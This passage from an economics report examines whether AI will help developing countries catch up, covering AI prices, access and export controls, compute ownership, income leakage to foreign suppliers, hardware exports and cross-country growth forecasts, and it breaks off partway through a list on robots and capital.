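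The price of a given level of AI capability falls fastest soon after models first reach it, by 75-fold a year. After two years, the decline slows to about 5-fold a year. A poor country that waits a year for a new capability can therefore get it for a small fraction of the original price, though firms in frontier economies will have been using it in the meantime.

A different method gives a much slower decline in prices. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built an index from 21,024 list prices, adjusting for how capable each model was. Zhu found that the price per token (a word or part of a word) fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 10 to 59 per cent. It did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but had data on too few of the cheapest models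 to test Epoch AI's result.

Roodman and Bye track the lowest price of doing a fixed task, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Roodman and Bye's rate is more relevant to a health ministry, which can pick the cheapest tool that is good enough. A software exporter in Bengaluru gains less from falling prices because it has to match competitors who use the newest models. In Zhu's data, the average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7 per cent a year.

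Nils Lehr objects, in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, that prices may have fallen partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses. If so, prices could rise again. Open-weight models limit this risk, because any company with suitable chips can rent out the models and undercut a supplier that charges too much.

To see how much these prices matter, suppose the government of a low-income country with 20 million people spends $10 a person on health each year, or $200 million. People make 30 million visits a year to 5,000 clinics. The health ministry pays for a tool like Penda's at 4 cents a visit, and gives each clinic a $20-a-month internet connection and a $300 tablet that lasts three years. Apart from the 4 cents, these figures are assumptions.

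| Annual cost | At 4 cents a visit | A year later, if model prices fall 40% | A year later, if model prices fall 13-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | $1.2 million | $0.7 million | $0.1 million |
| Tablets | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Internet | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Total | $2.9 million | $2.4 million | $1.8 million |
| Share of health budget | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

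The ministry could afford this. Even if the model were free, it would pay $1.7 million a year for tablets and connections. Training, supervision and an electronic record system would cost extra, and some clinics would first need electricity.

Schools might find AI harder to afford. The maths tutor in the Ghanaian trial cost about $5 a pupil. In a country that spends $50 a pupil each year, help with that one subject would take up a tenth of the school budget.

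### Dearer phones and missing connections

The AI boom has made phones more expensive, because phones and AI data centres both need memory chips. A 30 per cent rise would add about $40 to the price of a $140 phone, enough to cover a thousand consultations at Penda's price. Some people would buy a used phone instead or keep their old one longer.

Many people are offline, and not only in the poorest countries. The World Bank's 2025 report puts internet use at 54 per cent in lower-middle-income countries, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones. Fewer than 5 per cent of people in low-income countries have basic digital skills, compared with 66 per cent in high-income countries. Voice services that work on basic phones, such as Ask Viamo Anything, partly overcome these barriers, as does what the World Bank calls "small AI", tools light enough to run on everyday devices.

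### How long will good models stay open?

A country that rents access to AI from a foreign company depends on that company's willingness to keep selling it. Open-weight models reduce this risk, because a university in Dakar that has downloaded one can keep its copy even if the developer withdraws the model.

Open models are a fairly good fallback. The best ones that could run on a single consumer graphics card in 2025 trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. The strongest open models, which need more hardware, are some months behind the frontier. If the one-year lag still holds, a clinic with one such card could now run a model at least as capable as the one Penda rented in mid-2025.

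The future supply of good open models is less certain. Open models fell from 56 per cent of notable new models in 2020 to about 40 per cent in 2025, according to figures the World Bank takes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Meta used to release its Llama models openly, but launched its recent Muse Spark as a closed product. Training costs keep rising, and a company that gives a model away has to earn the money back elsewhere.

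The share of models that are open is a poor measure of access, because a developer in Dhaka needs only one good open model and loses nothing when more closed ones come out. A bigger worry is that the best open models now come from China, so their supply depends on a few companies and one government.

If new open models stopped appearing, how much a country lost would depend on what it uses them for. A program that teaches fractions well in 2026 will still teach them well in 2031, but a bank's fraud detection would soon be inadequate because criminals would be using newer models.

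### Languages with little text online

Most training data is in English, and models tend to make more mistakes in languages with little text online. They can also cost more to use in these languages, because words often break into more tokens. If a question in Amharic takes three times as many tokens as the same question in English, it would cost 12 cents instead of 4 at Penda's price. A ministry could probably afford the higher price, but would find wrong medical advice harder to accept.

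Most of the evidence on tutors and clinic tools comes from Ghana, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Kenya, where English is an official language. Pupils and health workers may gain less from AI in languages in which it performs poorly.

Developers can adapt an open model to work better in a particular language. AI Singapore has built models for Southeast Asian languages, and the South African company Lelapa AI has done the same for African ones. This takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, but it requires text or recordings in the language and speakers who can check the answers. Some developing countries have plenty of programmers for such work. In the World Bank's comparison of AI-related activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, India ranked above every rich country except the United States.

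### American and Chinese export rules

Governments can also restrict access. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes two changes that matter for developing economies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary:

- Advanced AI chips require a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the data centre is.
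- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States.

The US Commerce Department's export control bureau says, without naming China, that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country (BIS 2026). Chips are also smuggled, and trade data suggest that $3 billion worth reached China this way through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

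An American cloud company can still import chips for a data centre in Jakarta without a licence, as long as the exporter reports the sale, but an Indonesian company needs a licence. A hospital in Jakarta can rent AI from either. The licensing rule therefore does little to stop Indonesians from using AI, but makes it harder for them to own the computers it runs on.

The rule could affect poorer countries indirectly, through open-weight models. Chinese AI companies have been using overseas data centres to access Nvidia chips that they could not import. If they lose that access, they may take longer to train new open-weight models, and developers in Nairobi or Dhaka would have to wait for them.

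China has its own export controls. In 2020 it began requiring companies to get a licence to export several AI technologies, including algorithms that recommend content to individual users.

If China applied such controls to new open-weight models, developers abroad could keep using models they had already downloaded, but the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing later ones.

The American rule lets most customers in developing economies rent AI over the internet. But a foreign government or company could cut off rented access faster than any other kind.

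### Build a computing centre or rent?

A national computing centre could let a country keep its medical and tax records at home, give its researchers somewhere to adapt models, and allow it to go on using AI if a foreign supplier withdrew. It would not make the country independent. By the Oxford researchers' strictest definition, a country controls its computing power only if domestic companies operate data centres on its territory. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet that definition, and most of the chips in the census come from one American company, Nvidia.

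Large American technology companies now sell governments "sovereign AI" packages. These can give a country more control over equipment, data and local versions of models, but they often change how it depends on foreign suppliers without ending that dependence, according to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*.

Armenia's 50,000 chips are part of a $4 billion investment, or up to $80,000 a chip. At that price, a modest national centre with 1,000 chips would cost $80 million. Spread over five years, that is $1.83 an hour for each chip if the centre uses it around the clock, but $7.31 if the chip is idle three quarters of the time. If similar chips rent for $3 an hour, the centre would have to use its own chips 61 per cent of the time to match the rental price, before paying for electricity and staff.

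A small country would struggle to keep its own chips in use. Adapting a model takes many chips for a few weeks and then leaves them idle, and clinics send models few questions at night. Several countries could share a regional centre, so that one could use the chips when another didn't need them. Each would then depend on the host country's government and power supply.

Cheap electricity does little to reduce the cost of computing. Lokshin, an economist at the World Bank, calculates that hardware makes up about 90 per cent of that cost. Chips cost much the same everywhere, so total costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent across 85 countries. Borrowing costs matter more than power prices. If a company in a developing country pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud provider, each chip-hour costs about 29 cents more, roughly four times the difference in electricity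 costs among the 20 cheapest countries. Kyrgyzstan would be the cheapest producer, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in expanding it.

Renting avoids the up-front cost. A ministry can start with ten clinics, stop if the tool doesn't work, and switch to a better model without replacing any hardware. At 4 cents a visit, the $80 million for a national centre would pay for 2 billion visits, or 67 years of visits in the imagined country above. Grigorian (2026) argues in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that governments with high debts have little room for expensive AI industrial policy, but can still make it easier for businesses to use AI productively.

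Renting is risky because a supplier may raise its price, withdraw a model or have to obey an order from its own government. The World Bank warns that companies that own several layers of the business, from chips to apps, can also lock customers in. A ministry can protect itself by using at least two suppliers, ideally from different countries, and keeping its records in a format that both can use. It can also test an open-weight model in advance as a fallback for hospitals.

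India has enough companies and researchers to keep a national computing centre busy. Malawi probably does not, but it could run an open model on a few local servers for its most sensitive records and rent computing power for other work.

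## Who keeps the income that AI creates

Firms and public services in poor countries mostly rent AI from foreign companies, so part of what they gain goes abroad. The expertise argument requires enough of the gain to stay in the country. Enough is likely to stay when AI does something nobody was doing before, such as giving a second opinion on a diagnosis for 4 cents, but this is less likely when a firm uses AI to replace staff.

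Suppose an accounting firm in São Paulo replaces 10 of its 30 employees with a foreign AI agent and keeps the same local clients:

| Per year | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Wages | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Paid to the foreign AI supplier | $0 | $100,000 |
| Owners' profit | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Income that stays in Brazil | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

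Revenue per employee rises by half and the owners earn more, but Brazil earns $100,000 less from the firm. The country breaks even only if the ten former employees find work that together produces at least $100,000 a year, half of what they earned before.

### An economy that imports agents

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. The model has five main parts:

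- Tradable firms sell at the world price, both abroad and at home. They can hand some tasks to foreign AI agents.
- Local services, such as accounting and customer support, can also use agents but sell only at home.
- A human-only sector, such as personal care, can take on displaced workers as long as local customers can pay them.
- A wage floor is the lowest pay for which people will work. Once wages reach it, further displacement leaves people without paid work instead of lowering wages.
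- A foreign supplier takes a share of what each buyer saves by using an agent.

The last of these sets the price of an agent:

*price = supplier's share × cost of a person + (1 − supplier's share) × supplier's own cost*

If a person does a task for $100 and the agent costs the supplier $2 to run, a supplier with a 0.3 share of the $98 difference charges $31.40.

The country does not borrow, so it has to pay for agents with exports. That gives the formula for national income:

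*E = (1 − μₜ) Yₜ / (γₜ + γₙ μₙ)*

- *E* is national income, which equals total spending.
- *Yₜ* is the output of tradable firms.
- *μₜ* and *μₙ* are the shares of revenue that tradable firms and local services pay for foreign agents.
- *γₜ* and *γₙ* are the shares of spending that go to tradable goods and local services.

In a hypothetical country, tradable output is $36 billion, and people spend 36 per cent of their income on tradable goods, 40 per cent on local services and 24 per cent on the human-only sector. With no agents, income is 36 / 0.36, or $100 billion. If local service firms pay a tenth of their revenue to foreign suppliers and tradable output stays the same, income is 36 / (0.36 + 0.40 × 0.1), or $90 billion.

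Income falls by $10 billion, although the foreign suppliers receive only $3.6 billion. At first, local firms send abroad $4 billion that they used to pay their staff. The staff would have spent 60 cents of each dollar in ways that earned income for other local people, so these people lose $2.4 billion and cut their own spending. The losses of $4 billion, $2.4 billion, $1.44 billion and so on add up to $10 billion.

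To keep income at $100 billion, tradable output would have to grow by 11 per cent, to $40 billion. If tradable firms also paid a tenth of their revenue for foreign AI agents, that output would have to grow by 23 per cent.

The loss depends on a floor that stops wages from falling further. Without it, exporters would hire some of the displaced workers and sell more abroad. Levy Yeyati finds that with full employment, AI agents that save money raise the country's output, net of their own cost, though wages may fall. A wage floor is more plausible in Brazil than in Malawi, where few people can afford to turn down badly paid work.

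### How much a supplier can take

A fall in money income does not necessarily make people poorer, because agents can make services cheaper. Levy Yeyati therefore also measures domestic value added at constant prices, which tracks the quantity of goods and services produced, minus the imported agents used to make them.

On figures from Brazil's national accounts for 2014, giving one more local-service task to an agent raises this measure only if the agent costs less than about 15 per cent of what a person costs. For tradable firms, the limit is about 66 per cent. The supplier's share puts a minimum on the price. Even if an agent costs nothing to run, a supplier with a share of 0.3 charges 30 per cent of the cost of a person. The table shows what happens when a person costs $100 and the agent costs almost nothing to run:

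| Supplier's share | Price of the agent | Domestic value added if a local service uses it | If a tradable firm uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | $10 | Rises | Rises |
| 0.30 | $30 | Falls | Rises |
| 0.70 | $70 | Falls | Falls |

If the supplier share is above about 0.15, further use of agents in local services lowers Brazil's value added, however cheap the agents are to run. For tradable firms, the threshold is about 0.66. It is higher because lower costs let these firms produce more and sell it at the world price, which earns the foreign currency to pay for the agents. A local accountant can sell only to local customers, some of whom have just lost their jobs.

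For Mexico, the thresholds are 0.17 for local services and 0.45 for tradable firms. Using 2010 accounts or sorting industries differently gives local-service thresholds between 0.14 and 0.28 for the two countries.

Nobody has observed the suppliers' actual shares, so the thresholds do not show that Brazil is losing income. Falling model prices and competition from open-weight models suggest that the share may be small for basic model access. But a finished agent that handles a firm's accounts may carry a much higher margin.

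Low wages make the test harder to pass. Suppose an AI agent costs $1 a task everywhere, while a person costs $20 in the United States and $5 in Brazil. The agent then costs 5 per cent as much as a person in the United States but 20 per cent as much in Brazil, which is above the limit for local services.

Consumption can rise even when income falls. If income drops from $100 billion to $90 billion but prices drop by 15 per cent, people can buy about 6 per cent more. Income comparisons adjusted for local prices would show this as catching up. The government would still have less income to tax, and any debts in dollars would be harder to repay.

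### What a supplier without rivals would charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) studies a foreign AI monopolist that can charge firms a usage fee for each unit of work and a separate fee for access. The usage fee raises product prices. The access fee discourages new firms from opening, so customers have fewer products to choose from. Both fees send income abroad.

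Their formula separates the effects on living standards:

*new ÷ old living standards = (old ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (new ÷ old income)*

Here *α* is the share of spending on the industry that uses AI, *F* is the domestic licence fee each firm pays, *φ* is the access fee, and *σ* measures how readily customers switch between products. Suppose *α* is 0.3, *σ* is 3, unit costs fall by 30 per cent and income falls by 5 per cent. With no access fee (*φ* = 0), living standards rise by about 6 per cent. With an access fee as large as the licence fee (*φ* = *F*), they fall by about 5 per cent, even before counting the further income the access fee sends abroad.

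The monopolist can't charge more for AI than firms would pay to avoid hiring people. As more firms adopt AI, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and their wages fall. Hiring people then becomes more attractive, so the monopolist has to charge less. Athey and Scott Morton find that a monopolist typically charges the most that firms will accept. They recommend regulating both of its fees, because if a government caps only one, the monopolist can raise the other.

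Displaced workers may suffer what the paper calls "double harm". Their wages fall when cheap AI arrives. If the AI supplier later raises its prices, the things these workers buy become more expensive, but firms still don't hire them back.

Today's market is far from a monopoly, and Athey and Scott Morton expect open models to limit what suppliers can charge. But buyers may become more dependent over time. Levy Yeyati points out that when fewer people do a job, fewer learn it, and going back to human work becomes more expensive. If the cost of a person rises from $100 to $150, the supplier with a share of 0.3 can raise its price from $31.40 to $46.40 at renewal. A rival offering the same service for $20 would prevent this if the buyer could switch easily.

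### From formal jobs to informal work

In much of the developing world, people who lose a formal job sell food, drive taxis or do day labour, because they cannot afford to be unemployed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models a Latin American economy in which about half of workers are informal. In the model, formal firms use equipment, staff and imported AI to make tradable goods. Informal workers serve local customers without AI, and people can move freely between the two sectors.

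They then cut the price of imported AI by 1 per cent. This can help or harm the economy, depending on how AI affects formal staff. If AI mainly replaces them, firms need fewer of them and informal work becomes more important as a fallback. If AI mainly makes them more productive, formal employment, wages and investment all grow.

The model cannot show which case is more realistic, because Montes-Rojas and colleagues assume the outcome in each. They cite estimates that AI could automate 2 to 5 per cent of Latin American jobs and raise productivity in 8 to 14 per cent. These estimates favour the hopeful case, but employers choose how to use AI and may cut staff it could have assisted. A shift to informal work would also reduce tax revenue.

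### Export prices and taxes

Even if a country buys no AI, it can lose income if AI lowers the price of the country's exports relative to its imports. Korinek and Stiglitz warned in 2021 that this could leave whole countries worse off, because many developing economies export raw materials or the products of cheap labour, and AI may reduce the need for both.

In one of their models, rich countries combine imported raw materials with skilled labour, and the exporters of the materials receive a set share of world output. Suppose AI raises world output from 100 to 110 but reduces the need for materials, so the exporters' share drops from 20 to 15 per cent. Their income then falls from 20 to 16.5. But the AI boom could also help some of these countries, since AI hardware needs minerals they produce.

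A government can tax the winners from AI to compensate the losers if both live in the same country, but Brazil cannot easily tax shareholders in California to compensate a call-centre worker in Recife. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want international rules that let countries tax digital transactions within their borders. They also want competition policy to work across borders, because the governments of countries where the technology giants are based have too little incentive to keep the giants' markets competitive.

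A tax on foreign agents could recover some of the income, according to Levy Yeyati's pricing formula. If a person costs $100 and an agent costs $2 to run, a supplier that captures half the difference charges $51 without a tax. With a 10 per cent tax, the supplier cuts its price to $46.45 and the buyer pays $51.10 including the tax. The government collects $4.65, nearly all of it from the supplier.

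This works only if the supplier has a large profit to give up. A supplier in a competitive market already charges close to its costs, so its customers would pay most of the tax. The calculation also leaves out any change in the amount of AI that firms buy or in what it would cost them to hire people instead.

### Selling AI hardware

Money from AI also flows into developing economies, mainly those that make the equipment. AI-enabling goods, such as chips, electronics and data-centre equipment, rose from about 13 per cent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 per cent by the end of 2025, according to the World Bank. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for about a third of the export value in 2024. The largest exporters among them in 2025 were, in order, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand. *Mexico Becomes Eighth-Largest Exporter of AI-Enabling Goods*, in Mexico Business News,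 cites World Trade Organization figures that put Malaysia ahead of Mexico, with exports of about $200 billion against $100 billion, so the order seems to depend on the period or the goods included.

American demand has driven much of Mexico's growth. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, calculates that AI-related products made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products had grown by 73 per cent since 2023, compared with 3 per cent for other imports. Mexico supplies about a quarter of US AI-related imports, including electrical, cooling and networking equipment, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much More Than Microchips*. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* reports that Mexico has also become the largest exporter of AI servers to the United States, and that servers now rival cars as its top export there.

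Export value is a poor measure of the income a country earns from exports. If a Mexican factory imports $90,000 of chips and other parts and sells the finished server for $100,000, at most $10,000 stays in Mexico. Some goods also seem to cross the US border several times during production, and trade figures count their full value each time they leave Mexico.

China keeps much more. Foreign inputs fell from 34.9 to 27.1 per cent of the value of its electronics exports, according to ITIF's *Foreign Produced Content of Chinese Exports* (2022), an American technology think tank's summary of older data. That left China with about 73 per cent, close to the median of 74 per cent that the OECD estimates for all exports across 41 economies in 2024. By contrast, *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026) treats most of the value of Mexican servers as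 imported from Taiwan, China and the United States, and asks whether Mexico will ever make a significant share of the parts.

Assuming that Mexico keeps a tenth of the value of $100 billion in exports, it would earn $10 billion, or about $77 for each of its 130 million people. If it kept as large a share as China, it would earn about $560 a person. Some of that money would still go to foreign owners, because Taiwanese companies own several of the big server plants, including Wiwynn's in Ciudad Juárez and one that Foxconn is building near Guadalajara. Wiwynn is also investing $150 million in a factory and testing centre across the border in Texas. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas describes a division of labour in which low-cost manufacturing in Mexico supports higher-value work in the US.

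Trade figures do not show how many people make these goods, so any estimate is rough. If a tenth of export value stays in Mexico, half of that goes to wages, and a job pays $10,000 a year, each $1 billion of exports supports about 5,000 jobs, and $100 billion supports 500,000. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 47,000 people for each $1 billion of revenue. A country that lost service contracts to AI would therefore need more than $9 of new hardware exports for every $1 of lost service revenue to employ the same number of people.

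Hardware exports also depend on American policy and on the AI boom continuing. Exemptions from US tariffs cover about 69 per cent of AI-related goods, according to the Minneapolis Fed, and the US government could withdraw them. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports* warns that power shortages, public opposition to data centres or the end of an investment bubble could reduce demand.

### Data centres and local software firms

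Data centres attracted more than a fifth of the world's foreign investment in newly built projects in 2025, and Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia were among the ten largest recipients. The World Bank considers data centres an increasingly important source of foreign exchange and growth, but calls their potential to create jobs "a subject for debate".

Much of the money invested in a data centre leaves the country to pay for imported chips. On Epoch AI's figures, a centre that costs $1 billion to build costs about $24 million a year to operate. Even if all of that went to local workers and power companies, the country would receive only 2.4 per cent of the initial investment each year, plus taxes and temporary construction wages. The profits belong to the owner, who is often foreign. Local households and firms may also pay more for electricity.

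Local software companies may keep more of the income at home. The World Bank examined about 3,600 AI-related start-ups in developing economies. Of these, 72 per cent adapt existing technology for other businesses and 12 per cent do so for consumers, while less than 1 per cent try to advance AI itself, for example by building large general-purpose models.

Suppose the accounting firm in São Paulo buys its $100,000 agent from a Brazilian-owned start-up, which pays a foreign company $20,000 for the underlying model and spends the rest in Brazil. Brazil then loses $20,000 instead of $100,000, and it breaks even if the ten former employees each produce only $2,000 in new work.

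## Will the gap between countries widen? Models and forecasts

Even if a country keeps most of the income AI creates there, it catches up only if its income per person grows faster than that of rich countries. Most economists who have modelled AI's effects across countries expect poor countries to gain, but rich countries to gain more.

In December 2025 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) published *The Next Great Divergence*, which argues that AI could widen the gap between countries because they start from such different positions, according to PM Global's *New UNDP report warns AI could widen global inequality without coordinated policy* (2025). The first great divergence followed the Industrial Revolution. Britain's income per person was roughly 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today, according to Coefficient Giving, although Mali became richer too. The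 UNDP also estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific. The region could grow faster while the gap between its countries widens, because it includes countries as different as Nepal and China, which has nearly 70 per cent of the world's AI patents.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) makes the same historical comparison, to electricity and the combustion engine. It found that people in richer countries used Claude far more. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its population. But a country can use a technology heavily without gaining much from it, so forecasts also need an estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

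### Affected tasks multiplied by savings

Many of the moderate estimates use a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu applied to AI:

*productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks*

For the United States, Acemoglu starts with tasks that account for 20 per cent of wages and assumes that only 23 per cent of these will be worth automating within ten years. That leaves 4.6 per cent of tasks. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27 per cent, which lowers their total cost by about 14 per cent because wages are only part of it. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 per cent over a decade.

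Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same method and get a gain ten times as large. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, compare the two:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that AI could do | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% |
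| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Acemoglu's figure now looks too low. The World Bank's *AI's Economic Impact* (2026), a chapter of this year's *World Development Report*, cites a study that already attributes to AI a 2.2 per cent gain in American output per worker in 2026 over a January 2020 forecast.

The chapter also extends the method to 52 countries. The expected gains are more than twice as large in advanced economies as in emerging market and developing economies, where AI could do fewer tasks and fewer people use it.

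Poorer countries could make up for this if AI saved more on each task there, as the expertise argument implies. But the saving per task would have to be about 2.7 times as large as in high-income countries just to produce the same percentage gain. This estimate uses the World Bank's figures for the share of jobs exposed to AI (20.7 per cent in developing economies and 32.9 per cent in high-income ones) and the share of firms that use chatbots (20 and 34 per cent).

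In the World Bank survey, firms in poorer countries think AI will most likely raise their output by 11 per cent in three years with the same staff, while American firms expect 7 per cent. If AI develops rapidly, firms in poorer countries expect 21 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the United States. These are only managers' expectations, but they give reason to doubt the assumption that AI saves the same amount everywhere.

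### The IMF's model

Cerutti and colleagues scale AI's effect on each country's productivity with a formula:

*country's gain = benchmark gain × access × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure)*

The IMF's preparedness index covers digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 and the low-income group 0.35. In industries that sell mainly at home, such as health care and shops, 67 per cent of American jobs are highly exposed to AI, compared with 47 per cent in the low-income group. The formula therefore puts the productivity gain in these industries in the low-income group at (0.35 × 0.47) ÷ (0.77 × 0.67), or 32 per cent, of the American gain.

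The paper then puts these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. It runs a high and a low case, and both assume that every country has full access to AI. After ten years, AI has raised GDP by:

| | High case | Low case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies outside Europe* | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
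| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa* | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia* | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income group | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world, mainly low-income | 2.2% | 0.7% |

(*These groups include a few countries from other regions, such as Britain in the first. The low-income group consists of eight countries, including Bangladesh and Nigeria, that the World Bank classes as lower-middle-income.)

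Every group gains, and the gap widens only a little. If American income per person starts at 30 times that of a country in the low-income group, the ratio rises to 30.8 in the high case. It would stay at 30 if the poorer country grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster for other reasons.

Restricted access to chips and data would widen the gap. When Cerutti and colleagues represent these limits by halving the productivity gain in poorer countries other than China, the US GDP gain is more than three times that of the low-income group. The halving is an assumption, and it may be too harsh as long as firms in these countries can still rent AI over the internet. In another scenario, where every poorer country becomes as well prepared for AI as the best in its group, the gap narrows but does not close.

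A weaker dollar could also hurt exporters in poorer countries. In the model, AI raises American productivity most in services and less in ordinary factories. Wages rise across the economy, including in those factories, but the dollar weakens, which keeps the factories' prices competitive abroad. Exporters in poorer countries then face cheaper American rivals, whether or not those rivals use AI.

The model's main weakness is that a shortage of skills can only reduce the gain from AI, because it lowers a country's preparedness score. Under the expertise argument, AI is worth more where doctors and engineers are scarce, but the model's formula has no term for that. The model also has no foreign ownership, so it leaves out the profits that foreign AI suppliers take home.

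The World Trade Organization projects that AI will raise world GDP by 12 to 13 per cent by 2040, compared with nearly 4 per cent over ten years in the IMF's high case. It too warns that the gap between countries could widen, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI and the Global Economy* (2025).

### An early look at actual growth

In their Bank for International Settlements paper, *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect of AI in growth figures for 16 industries in 56 economies from 2022 to 2023. If AI was already raising growth, industries that rely on knowledge work should have grown faster than others, and by a wider margin in countries that were better prepared for AI. For example, finance should have outgrown construction by more in Denmark than in Peru.

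They found this pattern and concluded that AI is likely to widen income gaps in the near term. But the result is weak evidence about AI, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and few firms can have changed much in their first year with it. Finance and software may also have grown faster in well-prepared countries for other reasons, such as the uneven recovery from the pandemic.

SUERF's *Who benefits from generative AI?*, a policy brief on the paper, says only that AI could slow convergence, which is a milder outcome than a widening gap. A poor country whose growth lead over the frontier shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1 is still catching up, but more slowly.

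### What the World Bank's growth figures imply

AI might slow catch-up by raising growth more in advanced economies than in developing ones. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario, AI could raise potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent in emerging market and developing economies. Potential growth is the fastest rate an economy can sustain without pushing up inflation.

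| | Without AI | Most optimistic AI scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced economies | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Emerging market and developing economies | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Lead of the poorer group | 2.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Years to halve the ratio between their outputs | 25 | 56 |
| The same per person, if the poorer group's population grows 1 point faster | 38 | 275 |

Both groups grow faster with AI, but catching up takes more than twice as long. The growth rates are for total output, so the last row is a better measure of catch-up. The assumed difference in population growth accounts for most of the remaining lead in growth.

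These figures are an extreme case. Advanced economies grew at 1.2 per cent a year until 2025, so to average 3.6 per cent over the whole decade they would need to grow at 7.2 per cent a year from 2026 to 2029. The 3.6 per cent figure makes more sense as the growth rate once AI has had its full effect.

The drop in the lead may also come partly from how the scenario works. The chapter takes its growth figures from two World Bank economists, who also wrote *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). That paper's top scenario repeats the fastest ten-year productivity growth on record, which implies about 2.7 per cent a year worldwide, and uses common assumptions for rich and poor countries. If both groups reach the same rate, the group whose productivity was growing more slowly gets the larger boost, regardless of AI's effects. In two milder scenarios, productivity growth rises by 0.6 or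 1 percentage point. If this happens in both groups, the lead stays at 2.9 points. The World Bank calls the assumption of similar gains "especially optimistic" for developing economies.

A more cautious calculation falls between these cases. Albert, Selcuk and colleagues (2026), in *Global Monthly*, report a median estimate for the United States of 0.6 percentage points a year. If advanced economies gain that much and the poorer group gains half as much, roughly as in the 52-country comparison, the poorer group's growth lead falls from 2.9 to 2.6 points, and the time to halve the ratio rises from 25 years to 27. At that scale, AI would matter less for catch-up than ordinary differences in policy or commodity prices.

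### Adoption in 2035

The World Bank also projects how many people will use AI, based on the share of each population that uses ChatGPT. In 2025 that share was 24 percentage points higher in high-income countries than in low- and middle-income ones. In the scenario the Bank considers most likely, the gap grows to 46 points by 2035. If poorer countries instead catch up steadily and match rich ones by 2055, the gap shrinks to 7 points by 2035.

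A gap measured in percentage points can widen while poorer countries catch up in relative terms. In the likely scenario, the share of people using AI in poorer countries rises more than tenfold by 2035. If it rose from 2 to 25 per cent there and from 26 to 71 per cent in rich countries, the gap would widen from 24 to 46 points, but people in rich countries would go from being 13 times as likely to use AI as people in poorer countries to less than 3 times as likely. The scenario ends in 2055 with 95 per cent of people using AI in rich countries and 75 per cent in poorer ones, which narrows the gap to 20 points.

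The World Bank expects the pace of adoption to matter more than technical progress. If AI learns to do routine manual work, the share of jobs it could affect in poorer countries would rise to more than half by 2035. Rapid adoption could increase the number of users nearly 20-fold. But the projections of user numbers count anyone who uses ChatGPT, even for homework, so they are a weak guide to how much more a country would produce.

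Indermit Gill has also warned that AI could leave poor countries further behind if they are not equipped to use it, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026).

### When robots draw capital to rich countries

The moderate estimates assume that people go on doing most of the work. Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, ask what happens if machines can replace labour almost everywhere. In their model, the rich and the poor country differ in only one basic respect, which is total factor productivity. The gap between them then widens in three steps:

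1. Wages are higher in the rich country, so its firms already use more robots.
2. When robots improve, the country with more of them gains more. If robots produce 20 per cent of output in one country and 2 per cent in the other, making every robot 50 per cent more productive adds about 10 per cent to output in the first and 1 per cent in the second.
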